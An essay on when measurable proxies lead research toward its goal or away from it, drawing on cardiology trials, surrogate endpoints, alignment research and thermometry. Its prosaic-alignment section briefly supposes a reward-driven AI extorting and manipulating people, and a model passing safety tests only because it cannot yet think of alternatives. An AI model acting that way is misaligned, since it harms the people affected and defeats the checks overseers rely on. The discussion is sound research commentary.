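# When measurable proxies lead research to its goal and when they lead it away

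## What makes a measurable proxy a stepping stone or a diversion?

In research, a proxy is something easier to measure or study that stands in for the target, which is what researchers ultimately want to know or improve. A cardiologist whose target is longer life may track blood test results, and a school inspector whose target is good teaching may track exam marks. A proxy can lead researchers to the target or replace it as their goal. The usual illustration of the bad outcome is a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

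The joke dates back to at least 1924. *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites a version in the Boston Herald of 24 May that year, in which a man loses a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue and hunts for it in Copley Square. It entered the theory of research in 1964, when the philosopher Abraham Kaplan retold it in *The Conduct of Inquiry*, a book on the methods of the behavioural sciences. He named the mistake "the drunkard's search", though most people now call it the streetlight effect. Kaplan thought it spoiled a good deal of behavioural science, and also the philosophy of science, where his colleagues debated sentences like "all crows are black" and paid little attention to how scientists work.

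Daniel Yankelovich, an American social researcher, described a worse version in a 1971 speech. He called it the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense who had tried to follow the Vietnam War through figures such as enemy body counts. *Nothing matters*, an article on qualitative research, quotes Yankelovich's four steps. People first measure what is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. They then ignore the rest or put an arbitrary number on it. Next they presume that what is hard to measure cannot matter much, and finally they deny that it exists. The drunk still knows he lost his keys in the park and could go and look there, but someone who has taken all four steps no longer believes there is anything unmeasured to look for.

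Both stories are about diversions, which are proxies whose pursuit used up effort or did harm without bringing the target closer. Neither story covers a stepping stone, which is a proxy whose pursuit brought the field closer to the target. An example would be if the man searching under the lamp found a torch there and took it to the park.

How a proxy goes wrong depends partly on how it relates to the target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes proxies that cover part of what people value from proxies that are only correlated with it. Daily step count, for example, is a small part of health, and someone who cares only about steps will neglect the other parts. A correlated proxy may have no part in common with the target, so it is useful only while the correlation holds.

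### Why research cannot do without proxies

It would be simpler to work on the target directly. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, compared failing proxies in economics, ecology and neuroscience, and concluded that in any complex system this is very difficult or impossible. Their opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared the plague wanted fewer rats. Nobody could run a continuous census of the city's rats. Even a perfect census would not have told the officials which rat catcher to pay. So they paid for corpses and later for tails, which anyone could count and which plausibly had something to do with the number of rats. (Residents began to breed rats for the tails, and tailless rats turned up around the city.)

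People can reward or pursue only what they can observe, a limit that John and colleagues call legibility. They add a second limit, prediction, because a perfect proxy for a complicated goal would need a model of every consequence of every action. People also need to choose between options, and anyone who wants to rank them consistently, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, ends up placing them on a single scale, even if the goal has many aspects. A laboratory with ten candidate drugs and money to test only one faces this problem.

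Every field works on a proxy, so we learn little from the complaint that a particular field does. It is more useful to ask which proxies work, and when, because they don't always fail. John and colleagues argue that rewarding or selecting on a proxy creates pressure that drives it away from the goal, wherever there are many ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal. But they also list factors that limit this pressure. Some proxies have a direct causal tie to the goal, as biologists assume of animal signals that no animal can fake. Others stay informative even while everybody's score inflates. And sometimes the person using the proxy can tolerate the noise. Neth argues pragmatically that when the true value is too complicated to measure, a proxy at least lets people decide.

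### Three uses of a proxy

Whether a proxy is a stepping stone or a diversion depends partly on how people use it, because a proxy can be good for one use and useless for another. People may use it to measure progress, assess the current situation or identify who is in danger. They may keep the drugs, employees or computer programs that score well on it, or train a system to score higher. They may also study it to learn how something works.

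HDL cholesterol, the "good cholesterol" of health advice, is a clear case. In the Framingham Heart Study, which followed 2,815 men and women for 12 years, people with low HDL were more likely to develop coronary heart disease. Larger studies found the same, according to *High-Density Lipoprotein Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease*. *Inflammatory therapeutic targets in coronary atherosclerosis*, a review of possible heart treatments, rates HDL an excellent biomarker for judging a patient's risk.

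Drug developers then looked for treatments that raised HDL, expecting fewer heart attacks to follow. Niacin, a B vitamin, raises HDL. A trial called HPS2-THRIVE gave 25,673 high-risk patients standard treatment plus either niacin or a placebo, and followed them for 3.9 years. According to the same review, niacin made no difference to the rate of major cardiovascular events, and it increased diabetes and infections. Another drug, torcetrapib, blocks CETP, a protein that moves fats between cholesterol particles. It also raised HDL, but *Atherosclerosis Residual Lipid Risk*, a review of drug treatments, reports a 25% higher risk of cardiovascular events among the patients who took it.

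Neither result isolates the effect of HDL. Patients on niacin also took laropiprant to reduce flushing, and researchers attributed torcetrapib's failure to side effects that included a rise in blood pressure. Genetic studies partly avoid this problem. Some people inherit, more or less at random, variants that raise their HDL for life, so researchers can compare their rate of heart disease with everyone else's without using a drug. *High-Density Lipoprotein Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease* takes the genetic studies and the trials together as a sign that HDL is a marker of other problems and plays no direct part in heart disease. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* (2021) calls the genetic evidence inconclusive. On either reading, whether a drug raised HDL was a poor guide to whether it would help patients.

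Researchers did learn something about the causes of heart disease from pursuing HDL, even though it misled them about treatments. In a large trial, anacetrapib, another CETP blocker, lowered the odds of coronary events by about 9% relative to the comparison group. The researchers who interpreted that result attributed the benefit to the drug's effect on LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, and none of it to HDL.

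Medical regulators have built this separation of uses into their procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health sort biomarkers into seven categories, including markers of risk, diagnosis and response to treatment. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, a position paper on clinical trials, explains that each marker also needs a "context of use", a statement of what it is for. Approval for one use does not extend to other uses.

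A measure's usefulness can vary even more from one use to another when it scores people, because people react to being scored. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, gives the example of a police department that uses crime reports to help decide where to send patrol cars. If managers use such figures to reward and punish officers, the officers start trying to improve the figures themselves.

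### How to judge a case

To judge whether a past proxy was a stepping stone or a diversion, we need a measure of progress on the target, a date at which to assess that progress, and a comparison with what the same effort could have achieved elsewhere.

Papers, instruments and better scores on the proxy count as progress on the target only to the extent that they brought it nearer. For example, a drug that raised HDL substantially but did not save any lives counts as no progress on survival.

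The date of a judgment about a proxy matters because such judgments change. Before the large trials, HDL looked like a sensible guide to new drugs. In 2021, none of the four CETP blockers that had reached final-stage trials was approved for sale, but two drugs of this type were still in development, so any final verdict on CETP that year would have been a guess.

The comparison is the hardest of the three, since nobody can rerun the history of a field with the money spent differently. The best substitute is to compare the proxy with a rival approach from the same period. For HDL, that rival was LDL. Trials of several kinds of LDL-lowering drug, together with genetic studies, established that LDL causes coronary heart disease, so there was a better target and researchers were already studying it. Where no rival existed, a claim that the effort was wasted is much weaker, because even an unproductive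 proxy may have been the best option available.

Some cases stay undecided under this standard because the work is still going on, nobody has observed the target yet, or the comparison is too speculative to support a judgment. These cases are better left open than forced into either category. Whether researchers checked their proxy has to be judged from what they did at the time. Otherwise, someone who knows the proxy failed may assume they were careless and then cite carelessness as the cause of the failure.

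*Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) traces bad metrics to four causes: suitable data are hard to find, correlations are imperfect, people misuse correlations in ways that create perverse incentives, and people are confused about the goal. In one of its examples, the available data largely dictated the choice of the h-index, a score for scientists that its inventor recommended as easy to compute from a citation database.

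That list concerns the management of organisations. For research, four conditions that overlap with it are worth testing against the record:

- Somebody checked the link between proxy and target, and did more than notice that the two rise and fall together.
- Outcome data, meaning later observations of the target itself, came in and changed what the field did.
- Optimisation pressure, which is how strongly people or training procedures select for a high score, stayed within what the link could bear.
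- Researchers kept the central question in view while they worked on the easier one.

For decades, HDL research had no good test of whether HDL itself affects the risk of heart attacks. But trials did record which patients had heart attacks, and researchers eventually used those data to correct their mistake.

### Prosaic alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, including systems far more capable than their makers. In November 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that the field concentrate on "prosaic AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. It would be prosaic if developers built it with methods much like those they already had, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is work on making AI safe on the assumption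 that AGI will be built this way. Most of it now consists of experiments on current models.

Christiano's worry was itself about a proxy. He thought the likeliest way to build such a system was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and a numerical reward strengthens whatever scored well. He asked his readers to imagine a company run by such a program, with profit as its reward. The program might make cheaper goods, but it might also extort and manipulate people and pressure governments, and nobody could control it once it was more powerful than its owners and the police. Developers knew how to make a program pursue a reward they could easily calculate, but they had no method for making one pursue what the shareholders, or anybody else, actually wanted.

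He argued for starting at once because waiting would teach researchers little. The alignment proposals of 2016 hardly depended on details that developers would fill in later, such as the exact design of the network, so the problem was nearly as approachable then as it would be once the system was built. He put the chance that AGI would be prosaic at more than 10%, and thought that much of the work would carry over even if it was not. He also claimed, in effect, that current systems are a stepping stone, since he wrote that working with a concrete model was among the best ways to make progress even for someone certain that at least one big conceptual change was still to come.

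Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed. They held that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence first. Christiano answered that nobody had come close to showing this. He added that if it were true, strong evidence for it would be extremely valuable, because developers would know that they could not catch up on safety later and would have to coordinate beforehand.

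Alignment research differs from cardiology in that its target, the behaviour of systems more capable than any now built, does not exist yet. A cardiologist who distrusts a blood test can wait and see which patients live, but an alignment researcher cannot yet check a safety test against the outcome it is meant to predict. Every result on a current model is therefore a proxy, however careful the experiment. Taylor et al. (2016), in an early research agenda for the field, argued that a solution has to work on systems much more capable than today's, so it must not depend on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. A model may behave well in a test only because it cannot yet think of the alternative, and its behaviour in the test would not show whether this was the reason.

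John Wentworth complained in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that prosaic alignment researchers search under the streetlight, mostly picking easy problems and neglecting the ones that human survival may depend on. On this view, experiments on current models produce a steady supply of results, but very few of them help make a far more capable system safe.

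## Why is a correlation between proxy and target not enough?

Medicine has the most exact theory of when a proxy can replace a target, because drug trials can measure both. Researchers may have to follow thousands of patients for years to learn whether a drug prolongs life. A surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measure used in place of how patients feel, function or survive, gives an answer sooner and with fewer patients. Researchers usually choose one because it correlates with survival. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example of why that correlation is not enough.

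### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, about 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year. Around half of those deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that a disturbed heart rhythm (an arrhythmia) caused them. Many survivors also had extra heartbeats that started too early in the lower chambers of the heart, often without symptoms. Patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) pointed out that this was true however well their hearts pumped, so a weak heart could not explain the whole correlation.

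Cardiologists called the more worrying patterns "warning" arrhythmias and expected that suppressing them with drugs would prevent deaths. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also gave them to many people whose extra beats seemed harmless. The manufacturers estimated that by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

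The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute decided to test whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. It first ran a pilot study of about 500 patients, which showed that such a trial was feasible but was too small to show whether the drugs affected deaths. CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987. They had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989 they had done this with 2,309 people and found such a drug for 75% of them. Only these patients went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned each of them to that drug or a matching placebo. This design favored the theory, because a drug had already improved the proxy in every patient in the trial.

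In April 1989 the board that monitored the trial's safety looked at the results so far. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. The final count, published in 1991, covered 1,498 patients over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
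|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but this part also ended early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

A doctor treating such patients would have had trouble noticing the harm. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common with the drugs and with placebo, and patients who responded to treatment lived longer than those who didn't. Those whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer deaths from arrhythmia than those whose beats were hard to suppress, partly because their hearts were healthier to begin with. A doctor could easily have credited the drug for this difference. Showing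 that the drug was killing people required a comparison with similar responders who got a placebo.

The trial's own data make even the original correlation less certain. In *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*, Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991) found that patients with more extra beats were more likely to die or need resuscitation if they were taking the drugs, but found no such relation in the placebo group. The placebo group had only 26 such events, so a weak relation would have been hard to detect. But extra beats may never have been very dangerous for patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress.

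### What doctors could have known before the trial

Some of the evidence against the drugs was almost a decade old. In 1980 the British cardiologist John Hampton and his colleagues tested lorcainide, a related drug, in patients hospitalized with heart attacks. Hampton described the trial in a 2015 article for the James Lind Library. Lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, against 1 of 47 on placebo. The team attributed the difference in deaths to chance because they had designed the trial to measure arrhythmias. Under the rules they followed, they could treat a difference in an outcome they had not specified beforehand only as a hypothesis for someone else to test. Several journals rejected the paper, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993.

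Hampton's team had also lost interest in beta-blockers, an older type of heart drug, because they had little effect on arrhythmias after a heart attack. Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (1993), in *Effects of Prophylactic Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, later pooled the trials of both types. Beta-blockers lowered the odds of death by 19% in 55 trials, while the class that includes encainide, flecainide and lorcainide raised them by 14% in 51 trials. Ranking these drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats would therefore have put the harmful class above the one that saved lives.

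Reviewers had also looked at deaths before CAST. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* cites a 1983 systematic review that found no evidence that anti-arrhythmic drugs reduced deaths. A 1988 review of 14 trials found that the odds of early death were about a third higher with the drugs, though the margin of error included no effect. These reviews did not prove harm, but they showed that the expected benefit had not appeared in any of the data on deaths, while doctors went on prescribing the drugs.

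The number of people who died as a result is disputed. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands a year in the United States in the late 1980s. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997) compared drug sales with national death rates from coronary disease and found that the rates fell steadily while sales rose and then collapsed. An excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year should have been visible in those rates, but it was not. A rough calculation also suggests that these two drugs alone could not account for the highest estimates. If all 200,000 users had run the same extra risk as the patients in CAST, there would have been nearly 10,000 extra deaths over ten months, and many users had less dangerous conditions. The trial's result does not depend on any of these estimates.

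### Four ways a surrogate can fail

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew causal diagrams of the ways a proxy can fail. Fleming went through them again in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). In the ideal diagram, the disease affects the proxy, the proxy affects the outcome, and the treatment affects the outcome only by changing the proxy.

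Sometimes a disease affects both the proxy and the outcome, but the proxy doesn't affect the outcome, so changing the proxy won't change the outcome. For example, pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if they have more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Interleukin-2 raises the CD4 count, but according to Fleming, it has no effect on transmission. Like HDL, the CD4 count is still useful for judging who is at risk.

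The proxy may also lie on only one of several paths from the disease to the outcome, so a treatment that blocks only that path looks better than it is. Some hospital patients carry gut bacteria called enterococci that resist the antibiotic vancomycin and can cause dangerous blood infections. A trial that counted blood infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers considered counting how often a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut instead. But the bacteria can also live on the skin, where the drug might not reach them.

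A treatment can also improve the outcome without changing the proxy, so a good treatment looks useless when judged by the proxy. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells are bad at killing bacteria. Researchers testing gamma-interferon planned to measure bacterial killing in the laboratory, partly to avoid giving half the children three placebo injections a week. But they worried that this measure might mislead them, so they ran a trial that counted infections. The drug cut serious infections by 70% and had no effect on the laboratory measure. Beta-blockers after a heart attack seem to be a similar case.

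Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process, which adds an extra arrow from the treatment straight to the outcome. Fleming put the CAST drugs in this category. He also gave an example from kidney failure, which often leaves patients with a low haematocrit, the share of their blood that consists of red cells. The drug epoetin raises haematocrit, and a trial compared a standard dose with a higher one. Within the trial, each 10-point rise in haematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points on average, so going by the correlation, it should have cut deaths by at least 25%. Instead it raised them by 30%, probably in part because it caused blood clots.

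### The surrogate paradox

In the extreme case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the proxy and a better proxy is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 untreated patients die within a year. A new drug improves the proxy, and this improvement saves 1 of the 10. But the drug also kills 3 patients who would otherwise have lived, for example by damaging their livers. The number of deaths is now 10 − 1 + 3 = 12. The drug raises the death rate by a fifth, even though improving the proxy does save lives. Whether a drug reduces deaths overall depends on the size as well as the direction of all its effects, including those nobody has thought to look for.

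If researchers measured only the proxy, they might need just a hundred patients or so to conclude that this drug works. They would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 12 deaths in 100. So the evidence of benefit comes earlier and costs less than the evidence of harm, which may never be gathered if no one funds the larger trial.

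*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions, proposed by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, for judging the danger that a proxy will mislead: whether the treatment might harm patients by a route that bypasses the proxy, whether a common cause might explain the correlation between proxy and outcome, and whether the treatment might change the proxy in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. In the third case, for example, a drug could lower blood pressure only in the young, while lower blood pressure prevented strokes only in the old. Both average effects would be real, but the drug would prevent no strokes. If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the proxy is safer to use, but someone has to make that judgment from what they know of the biology.

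*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the arrhythmia drugs as its main illustration of the paradox. This example may combine two failures. CAST showed that the drugs killed people, but it did not show that suppressing extra beats would help even if a drug could do it harmlessly.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the year CAST stopped two of its drugs, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a formal definition of a valid surrogate. In the notation used here, Z is the treatment a patient gets, S is the surrogate, and T is the true endpoint, which is the target. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) quotes Prentice's definition, which requires a test of whether the treatment has no effect on S to be equivalent to a test of whether it has no effect on T. A trial's result for the surrogate then shows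 whether the treatment affects the target.

To check this in data, researchers look for four things. The treatment must affect the surrogate and it must affect the target. The surrogate must carry information about the target, which is the familiar correlation:

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The condition that does most of the work is the last one:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) is the probability of an outcome given the patient's value on the surrogate. The equation means that once we know that value, also knowing which treatment the patient got doesn't help us predict the outcome. The surrogate must therefore reflect the treatment's entire effect on the target.

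Haematocrit clearly fails this test, even though the correlation between S and T was strong throughout. Based on haematocrit alone, patients on the higher dose should have died at about 0.75 times the rate of patients on the standard dose, but they died at 1.3 times that rate. So a patient on the higher dose was roughly 1.7 times as likely to die as a patient on the standard dose with the same haematocrit.

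Prentice's criterion defines a perfect surrogate, but it is hard to show that a real one meets it. The last condition requires a difference to be exactly zero, and a trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Patients with the same surrogate value may also differ in other ways. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criterion does not account for common causes of S and T, and that comparing patients who share a value of S is not the same as setting S by experiment. A surrogate can therefore pass without being part of the causal chain. It can also pass because a drug's hidden benefits and harms cancel out, which may not happen with the next drug.

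A single trial also cannot show whether a treatment with twice the effect on the surrogate would do twice as much for patients, because it gives only one effect on the surrogate and one on the target.

### Trial-level association

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and other statisticians therefore moved the question from patients to trials. Take a set of randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the target. In trial number i, call the treatment's effect on the surrogate αᵢ and its effect on the target βᵢ. Each trial then becomes one point on a graph, and the statistician fits a line through the points:

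βᵢ = a + b·αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for. If it is close to 1, the effect of a new treatment on the surrogate predicts its effect on the target well. If it is close to 0, the effect on the surrogate does not help predict the effect on the target, however strongly the two measures correlate in individual patients. The statistical model also has to allow for the error in each trial's estimates of α and β.

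*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates from breast cancer that both seemed to predict outcomes very well in individual patients. One is pathological complete response, which means that a pathologist finds no cancer left in the tissue removed by surgery after drug treatment. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the rate of relapse, progression or death was less than half as high in patients with a complete response as in those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably produce better long-term results (the trial-level R² was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25).

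The other surrogate is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The analysis covered eight trials of drug treatment after surgery, with 21,480 patients who had HER2-positive breast cancer. The correlation between disease-free survival and overall survival was 0.90 in individual patients, and the trial-level R² was 0.85 after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. The surrogate is useful because it takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for a fifth to die.

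The low figure for complete response provoked a long argument. Defenders of complete response said that the analysis included only 12 trials, that these compared very different treatments, and that nobody had separated the molecular subtypes of the disease. Some concluded that the patient-level correlation should be enough. The limits of the analysis are real and leave it uncertain how bad a surrogate complete response is, but they don't turn a correlation between patients into evidence about treatments. The FDA takes a middle position, accepting complete response for accelerated approval but asking for evidence on long-term outcomes before it grants full approval.

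Buyse and colleagues explain why a surrogate can predict survival well for individual patients but poorly predict a drug's effect on survival across trials. Patients with mild, slow-growing tumours tend to do well on both measures whatever the drug, which creates a correlation even if the drug's effects on the two are unrelated. A drug can also affect survival directly, for example through toxicity, which makes its effect on the surrogate a weaker guide to its effect on survival. Doctors' responses to the surrogate weaken the link further. If a woman still has cancer in the tissue after the first drug, her doctor may give her a more aggressive treatment, which can save her life. The drug with fewer complete responses can then end up with the same survival as its rival. In that case the surrogate could be a true cause of survival and still fail at trial level, because doctors used it to choose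 the next treatment.

### LDL and HDL

LDL and HDL cholesterol are both proxies for heart disease risk. High LDL is correlated with more heart attacks and high HDL with fewer, so if correlation were enough, lowering LDL and raising HDL should both have prevented heart attacks.

LDL did not look like a convincing proxy for survival at first. Fleming cites a meta-analysis of 50 trials of early treatments, including diet, hormones and older drugs. These treatments lowered LDL by about 10% and had no effect on overall survival, because deaths from heart disease fell but deaths from other causes rose. Statins, which came later and were more powerful, lowered LDL by about 30%. In the statin trials, the size of the drop in LDL predicted the benefit to survival.

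HDL never passed a test of that kind. Torcetrapib, which raised both HDL and cardiovascular events, also lowered LDL, so both proxies wrongly predicted a benefit in its trial. But the drug had harmful side effects, so the trial could not show whether raising HDL was useless in itself.

Genetic studies avoid that problem, and in 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues applied the same genetic test to both kinds of cholesterol. They combined variants that affect each one into a score and asked whether people with higher scores had more or fewer heart attacks. The effects below are for a rise of one standard deviation in cholesterol, given as the odds of a heart attack, where 1 means no difference:

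| | Ordinary correlation | Genetic test |
|---|---|---|
| LDL | 1.54 | 2.13 |
| HDL | 0.62 | 0.93 (range 0.68 to 1.26) |

The two correlations were about equally strong, since an odds ratio of 0.62 is equivalent to one of about 1.6 in the opposite direction. The genetic effect was at least as large as the correlation implied for LDL, but it mostly disappeared for HDL. The researchers also studied a variant that raises HDL without affecting other known risk factors. The correlation implied that carriers would have 13% lower odds of a heart attack, but their odds were only 1% lower, with a range from 12% lower to 11% higher. HDL may still have a small benefit, but not one as large as the correlation implied.

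So random assignment, by trial organisers in one case and by inheritance in the other, distinguished the two proxies. More data on who had heart attacks at which cholesterol level would only have made the estimates of both correlations more precise.

### How often surrogates hold up

CAST and torcetrapib are famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often surrogates fail. Systematic reviews give a better estimate. In 2015 Vinay Prasad and colleagues gathered the published trial-level analyses of surrogates for survival in cancer. Of 65 correlations, 52% were weak (a coefficient of 0.7 or less) and 23% were strong (0.85 or more). In a weak correlation, the effect on the surrogate accounts for less than half of the variation in the effect on survival (R² below 0.5).

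These figures cover only the surrogates that researchers have studied, in cancers with enough trials to analyse. Researchers probably skipped many of the least promising candidates, and they could not analyse a surrogate if the trials never measured survival. The true rate among surrogates in use could be better or worse. This matters because regulators rely heavily on surrogates. According to *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Using Information-Theoretic Measure of Association*, 55 of the 83 cancer drug approvals in the United States between 2009 and 2014 used at least one.

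Buyse and colleagues list good surrogates for overall survival in colon cancer, stomach cancer, melanoma and prostate cancer, and all of them measure whether the cancer has come back or spread after the first treatment. In advanced cancer, where researchers measure whether a tumour shrinks or how long it takes to grow, most surrogates failed. A relapse is close to the outcome, and it is bad for the patient in its own right. Fleming remarked that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least" when discussing the colon cancer result.

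### What a validated link requires

*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* summarises international guidance on drug trials, which bases the case for a surrogate on three kinds of evidence: a plausible biological mechanism, studies showing that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials showing that a treatment's effect on the surrogate corresponds to its effect on the outcome. For extra heartbeats, researchers had the first two kinds of evidence, but no trial tested whether the effects corresponded until CAST.

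Even with all three, the link holds only for the conditions in which researchers established it. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* says that a claim about a surrogate has to name the clinical endpoint, the class of treatment and the population. The class matters because a new type of drug brings new side effects, which earlier trials could not have included in the fitted line. Lower LDL was a good sign for patients on statins but was little guide to the effects of torcetrapib. A similar problem arose with diabetes drugs, which doctors judge by haemoglobin A1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months. Troglitazone and rosiglitazone both lowered A1c, but troglitazone damaged livers and rosiglitazone appeared to increase heart attacks. In the ACCORD trial, treating patients aggressively to bring A1c down to normal increased deaths.

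Asked whether testing many kinds of treatment could solve this problem, Fleming agreed that a surrogate becomes more credible if treatments with very different mechanisms all show the same relation. But he added that lipids seemed to have passed that test until torcetrapib. He thought researchers also need to understand the disease and the treatment's other effects. Since that understanding is never complete for a complex disease, they still need trials that measure the outcome.

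A correlation can also weaken while the drugs stay the same, because the care around them changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the tumour grew was once an almost perfect surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that patients in the later trials had more effective drugs available after their tumours grew, so their survival depended less on the treatment being tested.

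Negative results have the same kind of limits. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the CAST results too broadly by avoiding flecainide in people with many other heart conditions, although the trial studied only heart attack survivors. The paper accepts the warning for the patients CAST studied and calls for direct evidence on patients with other conditions.

Validating a proxy is therefore slow. To fit a line through ten trials, researchers must wait for the outcome in each one, and the relationship may still not hold for the treatment they want to test next.

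## How can a proxy be tested when the target cannot be observed?

To validate a surrogate endpoint for survival, statisticians need trials that also recorded deaths. Psychologists can't observe prejudice directly and compare it with a test score, so checking one proxy for prejudice seems to require another proxy, which also needs to be checked.

*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, explains the problem. Someone wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, that nobody can observe directly. They observe Y, such as the height of a column of mercury, and work out X from a law, X = f(Y). Testing that law requires knowing X as well as Y, but the law is their only way of finding X. Chang's book describes how physicists dealt with this circle. Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, finds the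 same circle in measures of quality of life.

### Thermometers without a standard

Early thermometer makers marked the point where ice melts as 0 and the point where water boils as 100, and divided the space between them evenly. The boiling point was less fixed than they hoped. The NYU notes mention an experiment in which pure water at normal pressure did not boil until 112.2°C. The larger problem was that thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between the two points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26, so at most one of them was right.

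In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which thermometer liquid was the most accurate. He reasoned that if he mixed equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, the mixture's temperature should be exactly halfway between the two. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, halfway was 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton argued that such mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated, and the mineralogist René-Just Haüy argued that they were cooler. To settle this, they would have had to measure how much heat water takes up at each temperature, and that required a reliable thermometer.

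The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test in the 1840s. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed, because the glass expands along with the mercury and different kinds of glass expand differently. When Regnault's air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in ordinary glass read 354°C and mercury in crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers, which work by the pressure of trapped air, passed. Regnault filled two with air at different densities, and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Not every gas did as well. A thermometer filled with a sulphur compound was almost 3 degrees off the air thermometer by 320°C.

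Regnault's test of thermometers needed hardly any theory. He assumed only that a body has one temperature at a time, so two instruments that disagree about it cannot both be right. He did use a mercury thermometer inside his air apparatus to correct for the air in some thin tubes, but the tubes held so little air that an error in this correction barely affected the result.

His test ruled out mercury as a standard at high temperatures but did not prove that air was correct. If the pressure of air rose unevenly with temperature, all air thermometers would be wrong in the same way and still agree. The test could also have ended with two types of thermometer that each passed but contradicted each other, or with none that passed. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that Regnault had no final proof and had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build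 on. Better support came later, when William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, used thermodynamics to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, he and James Joule then showed by experiment that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new scale.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use it to build a better one, which may then correct the first. People first judged warmth by touch. Simple instruments whose liquid rose in the heat mostly agreed with touch, so people came to trust them, and later believed the instrument when the two disagreed. Numbered scales came next, and then comparisons like Regnault's.

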